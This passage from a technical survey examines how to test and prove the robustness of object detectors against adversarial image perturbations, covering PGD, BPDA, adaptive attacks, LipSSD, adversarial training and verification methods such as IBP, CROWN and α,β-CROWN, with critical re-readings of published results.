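A longer search can raise the measured success rate, but it doesn't change the share of images that are vulnerable. When Square Attack removes the detection in 27.7% of images, at least 27.7% of them are vulnerable within that perturbation budget, and the true share could be as high as 100%.

Even with access to the weights, gradient attacks also miss some perturbed images that would fool the model. Lucas and colleagues call a search of the whole region around an image infeasible, so they tested a grid of points in slices of one to six dimensions through that region. They compared the grid with PGD on an image classifier that uses k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and so makes gradients unreliable. Of all the images that at least one method could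 break within these slices, a single run of PGD broke 63%, 20 runs broke 91% and the grid broke 95%. On an undefended classifier, 20 runs of PGD broke all such images and the grid broke 98%.

Sometimes nobody knows whether a successful attack exists. In one experiment, Elboher and colleagues ran a verifier on their digit detector in 680 tests, each limited to five minutes. It proved 183 cases safe, found a successful attack in 240 and left 257 undecided. If a successful image exists in any of the undecided cases, the detector is not robust under this threat model, even if no attack ever finds the image.

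## How hard must an attack test search?

A successful attack proves that a detector is vulnerable on that image, because anyone can run the detector on the altered image and see it fail. If an attack fails, a search with a different loss, step size or number of steps might still succeed. A detector's accuracy under a given attack is therefore an upper bound on its accuracy against an attacker who has the weights and can search without limit.

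A defence is much harder to establish than to refute. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack defeats a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls robustness a "negative goal" for this reason, and advises researchers who have just built a defence to try as hard as they can to break it.

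A reported score can be far off, as it was for AARD, a detector defence from 2022. Its designers reported an mAP of 41.5 under a PGD attack on the classification loss. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) attacked the released model within the same budget of 8/255 and changed only the step size. The mAP fell to 0.7, lower than the 1.3 of the same type of detector with no defence.

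The original test used steps as large as the whole budget. If such an attack starts from the original image, each pixel value can only be 8 levels down, unchanged or 8 levels up. AARD also has a component meant to tell attacked images from clean ones. Li and colleagues found that it worked only on large changes, and that an attack that took several small steps got past it.

### When gradients mislead

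PGD needs a gradient that points towards a successful attack. Some defences remove or distort that gradient, so PGD can fail to find successful attacks that still exist.

The earlier toy detector computes its confidence in a car from two pixels using z = 40x₁ − 60x₂ + 5. On the image (0.50, 0.40) its confidence is 0.73, and PGD with a budget of 0.03 lowered it to 0.12. If a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before the detector processes it, a tiny change to either pixel no longer affects the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the image unchanged. An evaluator who ran only PGD would report that the defence works.

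But at (0.47, 0.43), where PGD ended up before, both pixels now round to 0.45. This gives z = −4 and a confidence of 0.02, so the defence has made the detector easier to fool.

Athalye and colleagues get around such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker applies the rounding when computing the output, but computes the gradient as if the rounding left the image unchanged. In the toy example, the first step of 0.02 leads to (0.48, 0.42), which still rounds to the original image, so the confidence stays at 0.73 and the attack seems to have failed. The second step, clipped to the budget, reaches (0.47, 0.43) and hides the car.

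Random guessing would also have exposed the problem, since about one in 13 random images within this budget brings the confidence below a threshold of 0.25. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign, because random sampling should not find successes that a gradient attack misses. A test result is also suspect if one large step works better than many small ones, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or if a larger budget doesn't help the attacker. Not seeing these signs is only mildly reassuring, because random noise rarely fools even a weak detector.

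Rounding makes the gradient useless because the output no longer changes smoothly with the input. Randomised defences make the gradient vary from run to run, so the attacker averages it over many runs. Defences that pass the image through a long chain of computations can make the gradient vanish or explode. For these, Athalye and colleagues search over different variables, chosen so that the gradient does not have to pass through the chain.

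They tested these methods on nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018. Seven relied on misleading gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. One of the other two defences was Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images. It kept 47% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and the attacks did not contradict its designers' claims.

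*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) develops attacks on thirteen published defences. For each defence, the researchers read its paper and source code for reasons it might fail, then wrote an attack to exploit them. An attack designed around a particular defence is called adaptive. The researchers conclude that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test behind it, but not that the ideas behind the defences are worthless.

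### Enough steps, starts and losses

For image classifiers attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255, Carlini and colleagues found that gradient attacks usually level off within 100 to 1,000 steps, though they cite a case that needed a million. Their check is to double the number of steps and see whether more attacks succeed. They note that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Attacks on detectors often use far fewer steps. TOG takes 10 by default, and Li and colleagues used 20.

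The number of steps an attack needs also varies greatly between images. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, tried to make at least one person disappear from the output of a YOLOv8 detector, with an L2 budget of 2.0 and up to 500 steps per image. With PGD, some images needed only one or a few steps, while the hardest typically needed more than 100. The attack still failed on some images after 500 steps. A test that stopped at 20 steps would have counted many vulnerable images as robust.

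Part of this variation may come from the step size, which Xu and colleagues give as 0.005. If that is the L2 length of each step, the attack needs at least 400 steps to reach the edge of the budget, and the step count mostly reflects the distance to the nearest successful perturbation. That would explain why their pre-attack estimate of this distance predicted PGD's step counts so well, with a rank correlation of 0.975 on street scenes.

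Using the estimate to give difficult images more steps raised PGD's success rate on the street scenes by about 3 percentage points, compared with giving every image the same number of steps with the same average computation. An evaluator with enough computing time doesn't need the estimate and can allow every image many steps, stopping when the attack succeeds.

More steps don't help an attack that is stuck, so Carlini and colleagues recommend random restarts and report that at least 10 work well. More steps also don't help if the loss is poorly chosen. Li and colleagues ran PGD on an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN detector. Attacking the box positions reduced mAP to 40.3, while attacking the class labels reduced it to 19.0. Running only the position attack would have made the detector look about twice as robust.

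The evaluator should also count an image as broken if any of the attacks breaks it, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. Suppose one attack hides the pedestrian in half of the test images and another hides the pedestrian in the other half. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image.

mAP makes it hard to pick the strongest attack on each image, because it ranks the detections from all images together and has no separate score for each one. A tester can instead keep, for each image, the attacked version in which the detector correctly finds the fewest objects, and compute mAP on those versions. This still gives a valid upper bound on the detector's mAP under the strongest possible attack, since the attacker could have submitted those same images.

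### A detector designed to be insensitive

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, took a different approach from most defences and limited how strongly the network can react to any change in its input. A network $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz if

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every image and every change, so the output never moves more than $L$ times as far as the input. When layers follow one another, their limits multiply. Twenty layers that can each stretch a change by a factor of 1.5 could together stretch it by more than 3,300. If no layer can stretch a change at all, neither can the whole chain.

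LipSSD applies this to the SSD detector. A convolutional layer can stretch a change by at most its largest singular value, a property of its weights. Capping only that value would let the layer shrink most signals, including the gradients needed for training, so Lébé and colleagues keep all the singular values close to 1. They also replace the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with one that sorts values within small groups. They change most of the pooling steps, which summarise neighbouring values.

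One pooling step from the original SSD remains and can triple the size of a change. By this calculation, a perturbation of L2 length 3 can move a raw class score by at most 9. Whether that is enough to make the detector miss an object depends on how far the object's score was above the threshold, and the paper doesn't derive a guarantee from this limit. The layers that output the box positions have no such limit, and NMS is unchanged.

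The limit also costs accuracy. Lébé and colleagues therefore tested a looser version, SLipSSD, which rescales the layers' outputs and so allows more sensitivity. They ran 40 steps of PGD on the class loss and on the box loss, 100 steps of DAG, and 50 steps of each of three TOG attacks. These are the mAP results on PASCAL VOC:

| Detector | L2 budget | Clean | DAG | PGD, class | PGD, box | TOG, vanishing | TOG, false objects | TOG, wrong labels |
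|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 3 | 78.7 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| SLipSSD | 3 | 65.1 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 19.5 | 24.1 | 40.0 |
| LipSSD | 3 | 56.6 | 25.7 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 | 41.4 | 52.0 |
| SLipSSD | 5 | 65.1 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 8.3 | 13.6 |
| SSD, adversarially trained | 5 | 64.1 | 15.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 33.1 | 32.6 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD, adversarially trained | 5 | 61.2 | 20.3 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 36.2 | 53.7 |

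LipSSD clearly resists these attacks better than SSD, but its score at a single perturbation budget ranges from 16.6 to 52.0 depending on the attack. The attacker chooses the attack, so 16.6 is the relevant figure. It is only an upper bound on the worst-case score, because a stronger attack could lower it further.

The same reasoning changes the comparison in the last two rows. Lébé and colleagues emphasise that adversarially trained SLipSSD gains up to 15 points on attacks that the training did not include. It does so on the TOG attack that causes wrong labels, but that is the weakest attack on both detectors. Under the strongest attack on each, ordinary SSD with adversarial training keeps 15.1 and SLipSSD keeps 13.2. These results don't show that SLipSSD's design adds any robustness against an attacker who can pick the best attack.

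The budgets are also small. A perturbation with an L2 length of 3, spread evenly over a 300 × 300 colour image, changes each value by about 1.5 grey levels. Changing every value by 8 levels gives a length of about 16.

The design did better on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. With an L2 budget of 1, the strongest attack reduced LipSSD's mAP from 76.8 to 65.3 and SSD's from 79.8 to 20.9. On runway images from flight simulators, LipSSD's lowest score was 20.3 and SSD's was 1.6, although the two had almost the same clean accuracy. Both tests used 1,024 × 1,024 images, so an L2 budget of 1 allows an average change of only a seventh of a grey level.

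### What a tailored attack on LipSSD might do

All the attacks in this protocol are standard ones that use the detector's gradients. Lébé and colleagues report no attacks designed around LipSSD's structure, and no random restarts, gradient-free attacks or transfer attacks. They chose the number of steps so that every attack would reach the edge of its perturbation budget. This is a weaker condition than running each attack until its effect levels off, because an attack that has reached the edge can still move along it and find a more damaging perturbation.

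LipSSD gives less reason than AARD to suspect misleading gradients. It has no rounding or randomness, and its layers are built to keep gradients from shrinking. Its accuracy also falls steadily as the budget grows, as it should in a sound test.

A tailored attack would most obviously target the unrestricted box output. An attacker could leave the class scores alone and push each box just far enough for its IoU to fall below 0.5. PGD on the box loss comes close to this, but it can keep increasing the loss by moving a box whose IoU is already below 0.5, when the attacker would do better to move the next object's box.

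Results for a second detector, built on the same principle from the one-stage model FCOS, fit this suspicion. On the runway images, its mAP was 67.1 when PGD attacked the class loss but only 37.4 when PGD attacked the boxes. Ordinary FCOS also did worse under the box attack, with an mAP of 2.2 compared with 16.0 under the class attack, so small runways may simply be easy to misplace. On KITTI, LipSSD's lead over SSD is so large that a tailored attack would probably reduce it but not eliminate it.

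### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the most common defence for detectors. In its standard form, it looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even after the attacker has done their worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x+\delta, \theta, y)\Big]$$

The weights change throughout training, so the trainer has to keep recomputing the attack.

Winter and colleagues used a simpler version. They attacked a set of training photographs, apparently once and in advance, and fine-tuned detectors on the results. They wanted to know which attacks make the best training material. These are the mAP results for YOLOv3, where the mixture is 75% OSFD images and 25% EBAD images:

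| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 |
| Unaltered images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| Mixture | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

Every detector trained on a single attack has a lowest score of 53.5 or lower in the table, while the detector trained on the mixture never falls below 64.8. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' different aims, since EBAD changes labels while OSFD disturbs both labels and positions. The mixture's training also included two of the three test attacks, which could explain its advantage. But the mixture also does better than either attack alone against CAA, which was not used in its training, so the two kinds of training image do seem to complement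 each other. Faster R-CNN showed a similar pattern, with a lowest score across all the tests of 62.1 for the mixture and 51.5 for OSFD alone.

When only a quarter of the training images came from CAA and the rest were clean, the detector regained 2 points of clean accuracy, but its mAP under OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0.

The high scores probably overstate how robust the retrained detectors are. Winter and colleagues tested them against "the same set of attacks" as the originals, and do not say whether they recomputed the attacks for the new weights. Several results suggest they didn't. For example, the detector trained on OSFD scores 73.9 under a weaker CAA attack and 73.5 on clean images, so the attack doesn't lower its score.

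Fine-tuning on unaltered images also raised the mAP under a weak EBAD attack from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the closer match between the new training photographs and the test photographs. The rise would also be expected if the perturbations had been made for the old weights and worked poorly against the new ones. OSFD, an attack that transfers well between models, remained almost as effective in the same comparison, which fits this second explanation. If the perturbations were reused, the table measures resistance to a fixed set of images, and an attacker with the new weights could lower the mAP much further.

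### Starting from a robust backbone

Li and colleagues computed their attacks on the defended detectors and report far lower scores. They focused on the backbone, the part of a detector that extracts general visual features. Developers usually start with a backbone already trained to classify images, then train the whole detector on a smaller set of images with boxes drawn around the objects. Earlier defences added attacked images only in this later stage. Li and colleagues started with a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled images.

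On PASCAL VOC with a perturbation budget of 8/255, this raised Faster R-CNN's mAP from 19.0 to 32.2 under the class attack and from 58.5 to 69.7 on clean images. Ordinary training gives 0.1 under attack and 80.4 on clean images.

In the second stage, Li and colleagues reduced the backbone's learning rate to a tenth so that detector training would not overwrite the robustness the backbone had already learned. The learning rate sets how fast the weights change. With this reduction, the mAP under attack was 32.2. With the same optimiser and the full learning rate, it was only 21.2, barely better than the 20.0 from a backbone without adversarial training.

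They repeated the experiment on COCO with a budget of 4/255 and three very different detectors, and measured mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Detector | Under attack, ordinary backbone | Under attack, robust backbone | Under attack, stronger robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 18.6 | 25.5 | 32.4 |
| FCOS | 17.7 | 25.2 | 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 18.4 | 27.7 | 32.0 |

All three columns include adversarial training of the whole detector. Within a column, the designs differ by at most 2.5 points, while each step to a better backbone adds 4 to 10 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for robustness than the parts specific to detection. They then moved computation from those parts to the backbone, which raised all three scores by about another point without slowing the detectors.

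These figures make the results of Winter and colleagues look even more doubtful. Li and colleagues' hardened Faster R-CNN keeps an mAP of 32.2 when each value can change by up to 8 levels. Winter and colleagues' version keeps 62.1 against EBAD, which can change each value by up to 50. The training data and attacks differ, but the most likely reason for the gap is that only Li and colleagues attacked the defended model. Their scores are upper bounds too, since they used 20 steps and report no restarts.

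### What an attack study must report

Carlini and colleagues warn against following any checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item on it. A reader still cannot judge an attack test on a detector without the following:

- the attacker's goal and the exact rule for success, including the IoU and confidence thresholds
- the norm and size of the budget, where in the pipeline it applies, and results for several sizes, up to one at which the detector fails completely
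- the detector's score on the same images without an attack
- the loss, step size, number of steps and number of random starts for each attack, with evidence that doubling the steps changes little
- whether the researchers computed the attacks on the final, defended weights, with gradients through every part of the defence
- which attack they designed for this particular defence, and which weakness it was meant to exploit
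- the result when the strongest attack on each image counts, as well as the result for each attack separately
- the code and the trained weights, so that others can search harder

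## How can one prove that no attack exists?

Proving that no attack can succeed means ruling out every altered image within the budget at once. Suppose an image $x_0$ contains one object with true box $G$, and the detector returns a single box $D(x)$. The claim to prove is

$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x-x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon:\quad \mathrm{IoU}(D(x),G)\ge\tau$$

This rules out misdetection. To rule out misclassification as well, the label must also be right for every such $x$.

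The claim covers every image within the budget around $x_0$, so it holds whether the attacker uses gradients, a substitute model or blind guessing to find an altered image. It doesn't cover changes to other photographs. Proofs for 100 test photographs therefore guarantee nothing about the next photograph the camera takes, although the share of test photographs with a proof is an estimate of the share of new ones that would have a proof, much as test accuracy is an estimate of accuracy on new images.

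A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, needs the detector's weights even if the attacker lacks them. With queries alone, it would have to run the detector on every permitted image, which is infeasible even for tiny images. With the weights, it can calculate how far the output could move. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes an annual contest in which each tool receives a network file, a specification and a time limit. The specification defines what counts as a counterexample, and the tool either finds one or proves that none exists.

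A sound verifier never answers "safe" when a successful attack exists. A complete one always determines whether such an attack exists, given enough time. Some researchers define completeness more loosely, as answering "safe" whenever no successful attack exists. By that definition, an ordinary attack that answers "safe" each time it fails is complete, but its answer proves nothing because it isn't sound.

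### Interval bound propagation

The simplest sound method, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces each pixel value with a range and calculates a range for every number in the network. Most layers multiply their inputs by weights and add a constant, $z = Wx+b$. If each input lies within $r_i$ of a central value $c_i$, then

$$Wc+b-|W|\,r \;\le\; z \;\le\; Wc+b+|W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the weights without their signs. Between these layers, many networks apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A range $[l,u]$ then becomes $[\max(0,l),\max(0,u)]$. The whole calculation takes about as long as two ordinary runs of the network, one for the centres and one for the radii.

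The earlier toy detector calculates $z = 40x_1-60x_2+5$ from two pixels, and on the image (0.50, 0.40) it has $z=1$. With a budget of 0.02, $z$ can move by at most 40 × 0.02 + 60 × 0.02 = 2, so it stays between −1 and 3. The confidence therefore never falls below 0.27. Because this is above the threshold of 0.25, it proves that no attack within the budget can hide the car. With a budget of 0.03, $z$ can fall to −2 and the confidence to 0.12, as in the attack PGD found.

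For class labels, the verifier checks whether the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label. If it is, the label cannot change. *TorchLean* (2026), a project that formalises neural networks in the proof checker Lean, calls this an "infinite-to-finite" reduction, because checking a few inequalities is enough to cover infinitely many inputs.

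In the toy detector the range is exact, but in deeper networks IBP usually gives ranges that are far too wide. Suppose two neurons both copy an input $x$ that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but IBP treats the two numbers as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Errors like this build up from layer to layer.

CROWN and the closely related DeepPoly keep formulas instead of bare ranges. They bound each neuron above and below by linear expressions and substitute these backwards until only the pixels remain. In the example, $x - x$ cancels to 0. ReLU is not linear, so for an input between $l<0$ and $u>0$ they enclose it between two straight lines. The upper one is

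$$\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

and the lower one can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. For $z$ between −2 and 4, the rectangle that IBP uses has an area of 24, while the band between the upper line and a lower line of slope 1 has an area of 6. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the lower slopes by gradient descent. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks IBP as the fastest and loosest of these methods and α-CROWN as the slowest and tightest.

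### From uncertain edges to an uncertain overlap

These methods give a range for each number that the detector outputs, but the claim is about the IoU. Cohen and colleagues therefore use an existing tool to bound the four edges of the predicted box, then a new calculation to bound the IoU.

Suppose a true box has edges at 0 and 100 pixels in both directions, and the first step shows that each predicted edge stays within 10 pixels of the true one. The predicted left and top edges then lie between −10 and 10, and the predicted right and bottom edges between 90 and 110.

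To find the lowest IoU, hold three edges still and move the left one to the right. While it is outside the true box, the move only shrinks the union, so the IoU rises. Once it is inside, the move removes a larger fraction of the intersection than of the union, so the IoU falls. Over any range of positions, the lowest IoU is therefore at one of the two ends. The same is true of the other three edges, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 boxes to check:

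| Predicted box | Combinations | Intersection | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 × 80, inside the true box | 1 | 6,400 | 10,000 | 0.64 |
| 80 × 100, shifted along its longer side | 4 | 7,200 | 10,800 | 0.67 |
| 100 × 100, shifted both ways | 4 | 8,100 | 11,900 | 0.68 |
| 80 × 120 | 2 | 8,000 | 11,600 | 0.69 |
| 100 × 120, shifted along its shorter side | 4 | 9,000 | 13,000 | 0.69 |
| 120 × 120, around the true box | 1 | 10,000 | 14,400 | 0.69 |

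The worst IoU is 0.64, which proves the claim for τ = 0.5. Cohen and colleagues call this the optimal bound. They correctly state that the minimum lies at a corner of the set of possible boxes, but their formula, read literally, compares only the corner where all four coordinates are lowest and the corner where all four are highest. Here both give 0.68, which is above the true minimum, so the formula must be read as covering all 16 corners. If the ranges of two opposite edges overlap, the box could shrink to zero area and the bound is 0.

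Cohen and colleagues compare this with a naive method that applies interval arithmetic to each operation in the IoU formula. The predicted box is between 80 and 120 pixels wide and equally tall, so its area $a$ is between 6,400 and 14,400. The intersection is between 80 and 100 pixels wide and equally tall, so its area $u$ is between 6,400 and 10,000. The union is the true area $a_g$ plus $a$ minus $u$. To find its largest possible value, interval arithmetic takes the largest $a$ and the smallest $u$, which gives 10,000 + 14,400 − 6,400 = 18,000. With a bar below for the smallest value and above for the largest, the bounds are

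$$\frac{\underline{u}}{a_g+\overline{a}-\underline{u}}\;\le\;\mathrm{IoU}\;\le\;\frac{\overline{u}}{a_g+\underline{a}-\overline{u}}$$

The naive method gives a lower bound of 6,400/18,000, or about 0.36, so it can't prove that the IoU stays at or above τ = 0.5. The bound is this low because it combines the intersection of the 80 × 80 box with the area of the 120 × 120 box, and no single box has both. The upper bound is 1.56, although an IoU can't exceed 1.

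The formula printed in the 2024 paper adds the intersection in both denominators instead of subtracting it, and uses the opposite end of the intersection's range. In this example it would put the IoU between 0.19 and 0.44, although the predicted box could match the true one exactly, giving an IoU of 1. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the paper's definition of IoU has the minus sign.

For a 100-pixel box and τ = 0.5, the naive method can prove the claim only if each edge stays within about 6.5 pixels of the true one, while the optimal method allows about 14.6.

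Even the optimal bound is exact only for edges that move independently. SSD and the YOLO models that *IoUCert* covers predict a centre, a width and a height instead. Suppose the centre can move by 5 pixels in each direction and the width and height are between 90 and 110. Each edge can then move by 10 pixels, as before, but the 80 × 80 box is now impossible, and the worst case is a 90 × 90 box inside the true one, with an IoU of 0.81. *IoUCert* gets this tighter bound by working with the ranges of the centre and size, which leaves at most 169 candidate boxes to check. On an SSD detector, its IoU ranges were at least 50% narrower than those from the method of Cohen and colleagues. Total verification time was about the same with either method, because the tighter bounds take longer to compute.

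### Proofs for runways and digits

Cohen and colleagues chose 40 images of handwritten digits and 40 of runways. Both networks are small, with two or three convolutional layers followed by two or three fully connected ones, and each outputs only the four edges of one box. The table gives the percentage of runway images for which a proof was found at τ = 0.5 under noise. CROWN-IBP is a mixed method that needs less computation, using plain ranges for the hidden layers and linear formulas for the output.

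| Noise budget ε | In grey levels | CROWN, naive IoU | CROWN-IBP, optimal IoU | CROWN, optimal IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.10 | 25.0 | 8.3 | 97.2 |
| 0.0006 | 0.15 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| 0.0008 | 0.20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 |

The bounds in both steps have to be tight. At ε = 0.0004, switching from the naive to the optimal IoU bound raised the share from 25.0% to 97.2%, but with CROWN-IBP in the first step, the share was only 8.3% even with the optimal bound. Plain IBP in the first step never produced a proof for either dataset. The optimal IoU calculation adds very little time, since bounding the network takes nearly all of the computation.

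(The percentages fit 36 images rather than 40: 35 of 36 is 97.2%, and 10 of 36 is 27.8%. Presumably Cohen and colleagues left out four images that the detector already got wrong.)

At a fifth of a grey level, the method fails to prove that about 72% of the images are safe. They may still be safe, because a proof can fail either because an attack exists or because the bounds are too loose, and the method doesn't distinguish between the two. The same caution applies to a test on a simulated landing approach, where Cohen and colleagues changed the brightness by up to 0.002, or half a grey level. The lower bound on the IoU fell as low as 0.34 when the aircraft was far from the runway, and they conclude that the detector is unstable at that distance. This is plausible, since a small runway leaves little room for error, but the bound doesn't show that any permitted change actually lowers the IoU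 to 0.34.

Cohen and colleagues also considered a landing system in which a second network finds the runway's corners in a crop around the detected box. Another group had verified a network for that task, and all of its test cases passed only at a noise level of 0.00000001, less than three millionths of a grey level. For the detector, the figure was 0.0002. Cohen and colleagues take the smaller number as the limit for the whole system and call this combination naive. This doesn't prove the whole system robust, because a perturbation that moves the detected box also moves the crop, so the second network receives an image that its proof may not cover.

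### Making the IoU part of the network

Elboher and colleagues wanted to use a general-purpose verifier without writing a separate IoU calculation. Such verifiers accept conditions on a network's outputs, so the team added layers that compute the intersection $A_I$ and the union $A_U$ from the predicted box. Finding the edges of the intersection requires maxima and minima, which can be written with ReLU: $\max(a,b)=a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ and $\min(a,b)=a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$.

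The IoU itself requires a division, which most verifiers don't support. But the union is positive, so

$$\frac{A_I}{A_U}>\tau \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad A_I-\tau A_U>0$$

A final layer computes the right-hand expression, and the verifier has to prove that it stays positive. For the 80 × 80 box in the example, the expression equals 6,400 − 0.5 × 10,000 = 1,400. The condition is linear in the two areas, and Elboher and colleagues call it linear, but each area is a width times a height, and both depend on the image. The verifier therefore has to handle products as well as ReLU.

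Avoiding division lets existing tools handle the question, but it doesn't tighten the bounds. With the naive ranges from before, the lowest value of the expression is 6,400 − 0.5 × 18,000 = −2,600, so the proof fails as it did with division. *IoUCert* criticises the encoding for loose bounds on maxima, minima and division, but it cites the paper under its earlier title. The criticism of division doesn't apply to the revised version, which has no division but still has maxima, minima and products.

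### Attack, then bound, then split

Elboher and colleagues gave the extended network to the verifier α,β-CROWN. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify* that α,β-CROWN won the verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025. The verifier works in three stages, each needing more computation than the last. First it runs an attack, and if that succeeds, the answer is "unsafe". Otherwise it computes fast CROWN-type bounds, and if they prove the property, the answer is "safe". If neither stage settles the question, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately, which is called branch and bound.

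Splitting helps because narrower ranges give tighter bounds. The naive IoU method failed with a bound of 0.36 when each edge had a 20-pixel range. Halving each edge's range gives 16 cases. In 15 of them the naive lower bound is at least 0.52, which proves the claim for τ = 0.5. In the remaining case, where every edge is on or inside the true box, the bound is 0.47. Halving the left edge's range in that case gives bounds of 0.515 and 0.489, and halving the right edge's range in the case that is still unsolved gives 0.508 and 0.535. The naive method therefore proves the claim for every possible box, using 18 cases.

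For large images, α,β-CROWN mostly splits on neurons instead. If the input to a ReLU might be negative or positive, the verifier considers the two cases separately. In each case the ReLU is exactly linear, so the lines that enclosed it are no longer needed. The "β" refers to a way of including these splits in the bound calculation so that a graphics processor can handle many cases at once.

In principle, this settles any question about a ReLU network with linear layers. But 50 undecided neurons can produce 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, cases, so in practice the verifier depends on bounds that eliminate most cases early. Zhou and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. A verifier with a time limit therefore needs a third possible result, "unknown".

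Ruling out misclassification requires two proofs, one that the box stays in place and one that the label stays right. A counterexample to either is enough for a verdict of "unsafe". Elboher and colleagues run the attacks for both, then the fast bounds for both, and then the splitting. One proof may be easy and the other very hard, so they alternate between the two and double the time limit each round, which keeps the harder one from using up all the time before the verifier has tried the easier one.

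### Results on three datasets

Elboher and colleagues trained one network for each of their datasets, MNIST-OD (digits), LARD (runways) and GTSRB (traffic signs), using the design of Cohen and colleagues. The digit network has about 2 million parameters and labels 98.4% of digits correctly, with a mean IoU of 0.864. The runway network has 16.9 million parameters, but with the layer sizes that Cohen and colleagues give, over 99% of them are in a single layer that connects the last image features to 128 neurons, so the total doesn't make the network comparable to a full-size detector. The total exactly matches an input of 256 × 256 pixels, although Elboher and colleagues list the runway images as 224 × 224.

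The verifier was fast at the largest and smallest budgets. At the five largest, an "unsafe" answer took 0.005 seconds on average, and at the five smallest, a "safe" answer took 0.011 seconds. These averages exclude tests that exceeded five minutes, which were fewer than 12% of the total. The hard cases are at intermediate budgets, which are too small for an attack to succeed easily and too large for the fast bounds to prove safety.

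They also compared α,β-CROWN with the interval methods on digits and runways, again with a limit of five minutes per test:

| Method | Digits: safe | Unsafe | Unknown | Runways: safe | Unsafe | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive IoU | 102 | 0 | 578 | 61 | 0 | 659 |
| Optimal IoU | 182 | 0 | 498 | 90 | 0 | 630 |
| CROWN-IBP, naive IoU | 207 | 0 | 473 | 235 | 0 | 485 |
| CROWN-IBP, optimal IoU | 240 | 0 | 440 | 263 | 0 | 457 |
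| α,β-CROWN | 183 | 240 | 257 | 135 | 259 | 286 |

The last runway row contains an error. Its entries add up to 680 tests, while every other runway row adds up to 720. The paper's text reports 434 solved runway tests for α,β-CROWN, but the table lists only 394 (135 + 259). With 434, the row would total 720, so 40 solved tests are probably missing from the "safe" or "unsafe" column. The November 2024 revision still contains the discrepancy.

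Elboher and colleagues emphasise that α,β-CROWN solved far more tests than the best interval method (423 against 240 on digits) and was the only method to find unsafe cases. But interval methods only try to prove safety, so they could not have found any. Running PGD before them would have found unsafe cases with little extra compute.

The best interval method gave more "safe" answers than α,β-CROWN, proving 240 digit tests safe against 183. If both methods are sound, at least 57 digit tests were safe and α,β-CROWN failed to prove it. This is likely because the interval method uses the exact minimum in the IoU step, while α,β-CROWN has to bound a chain of maxima, minima and products. The comparison also omits the strongest interval method, full CROWN with the optimal IoU bound, which Elboher and colleagues could not run at their budgets. That method did much better than CROWN-IBP in the experiments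 of Cohen and colleagues.

If the two methods ran on the same tests, their combined answers show that at least 240 of the 680 digit tests are safe and at least 240 are unsafe, so at most 200 remain undecided. The detector is then robust in between 35% and 65% of the tests. An attack alone could have provided only the upper limit.

The reported times are less useful. Elboher and colleagues give an average of 2.73 seconds per digit test for α,β-CROWN and between 0.0001 and 0.01 seconds for the interval methods. The interval times are nearly the same with and without CROWN-IBP, so they probably include only the IoU step and exclude the much slower work of bounding the network. The 2.73-second average can't include many tests that ran for the full five minutes. If all 257 unknown cases had run that long, the average would be at least 113 seconds.

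### What the proofs leave out

Both studies are early work on single objects without NMS, and *IoUCert* describes their networks as toy models. With an ordinary detector, the attacker can also try to change which candidate box the detector selects.

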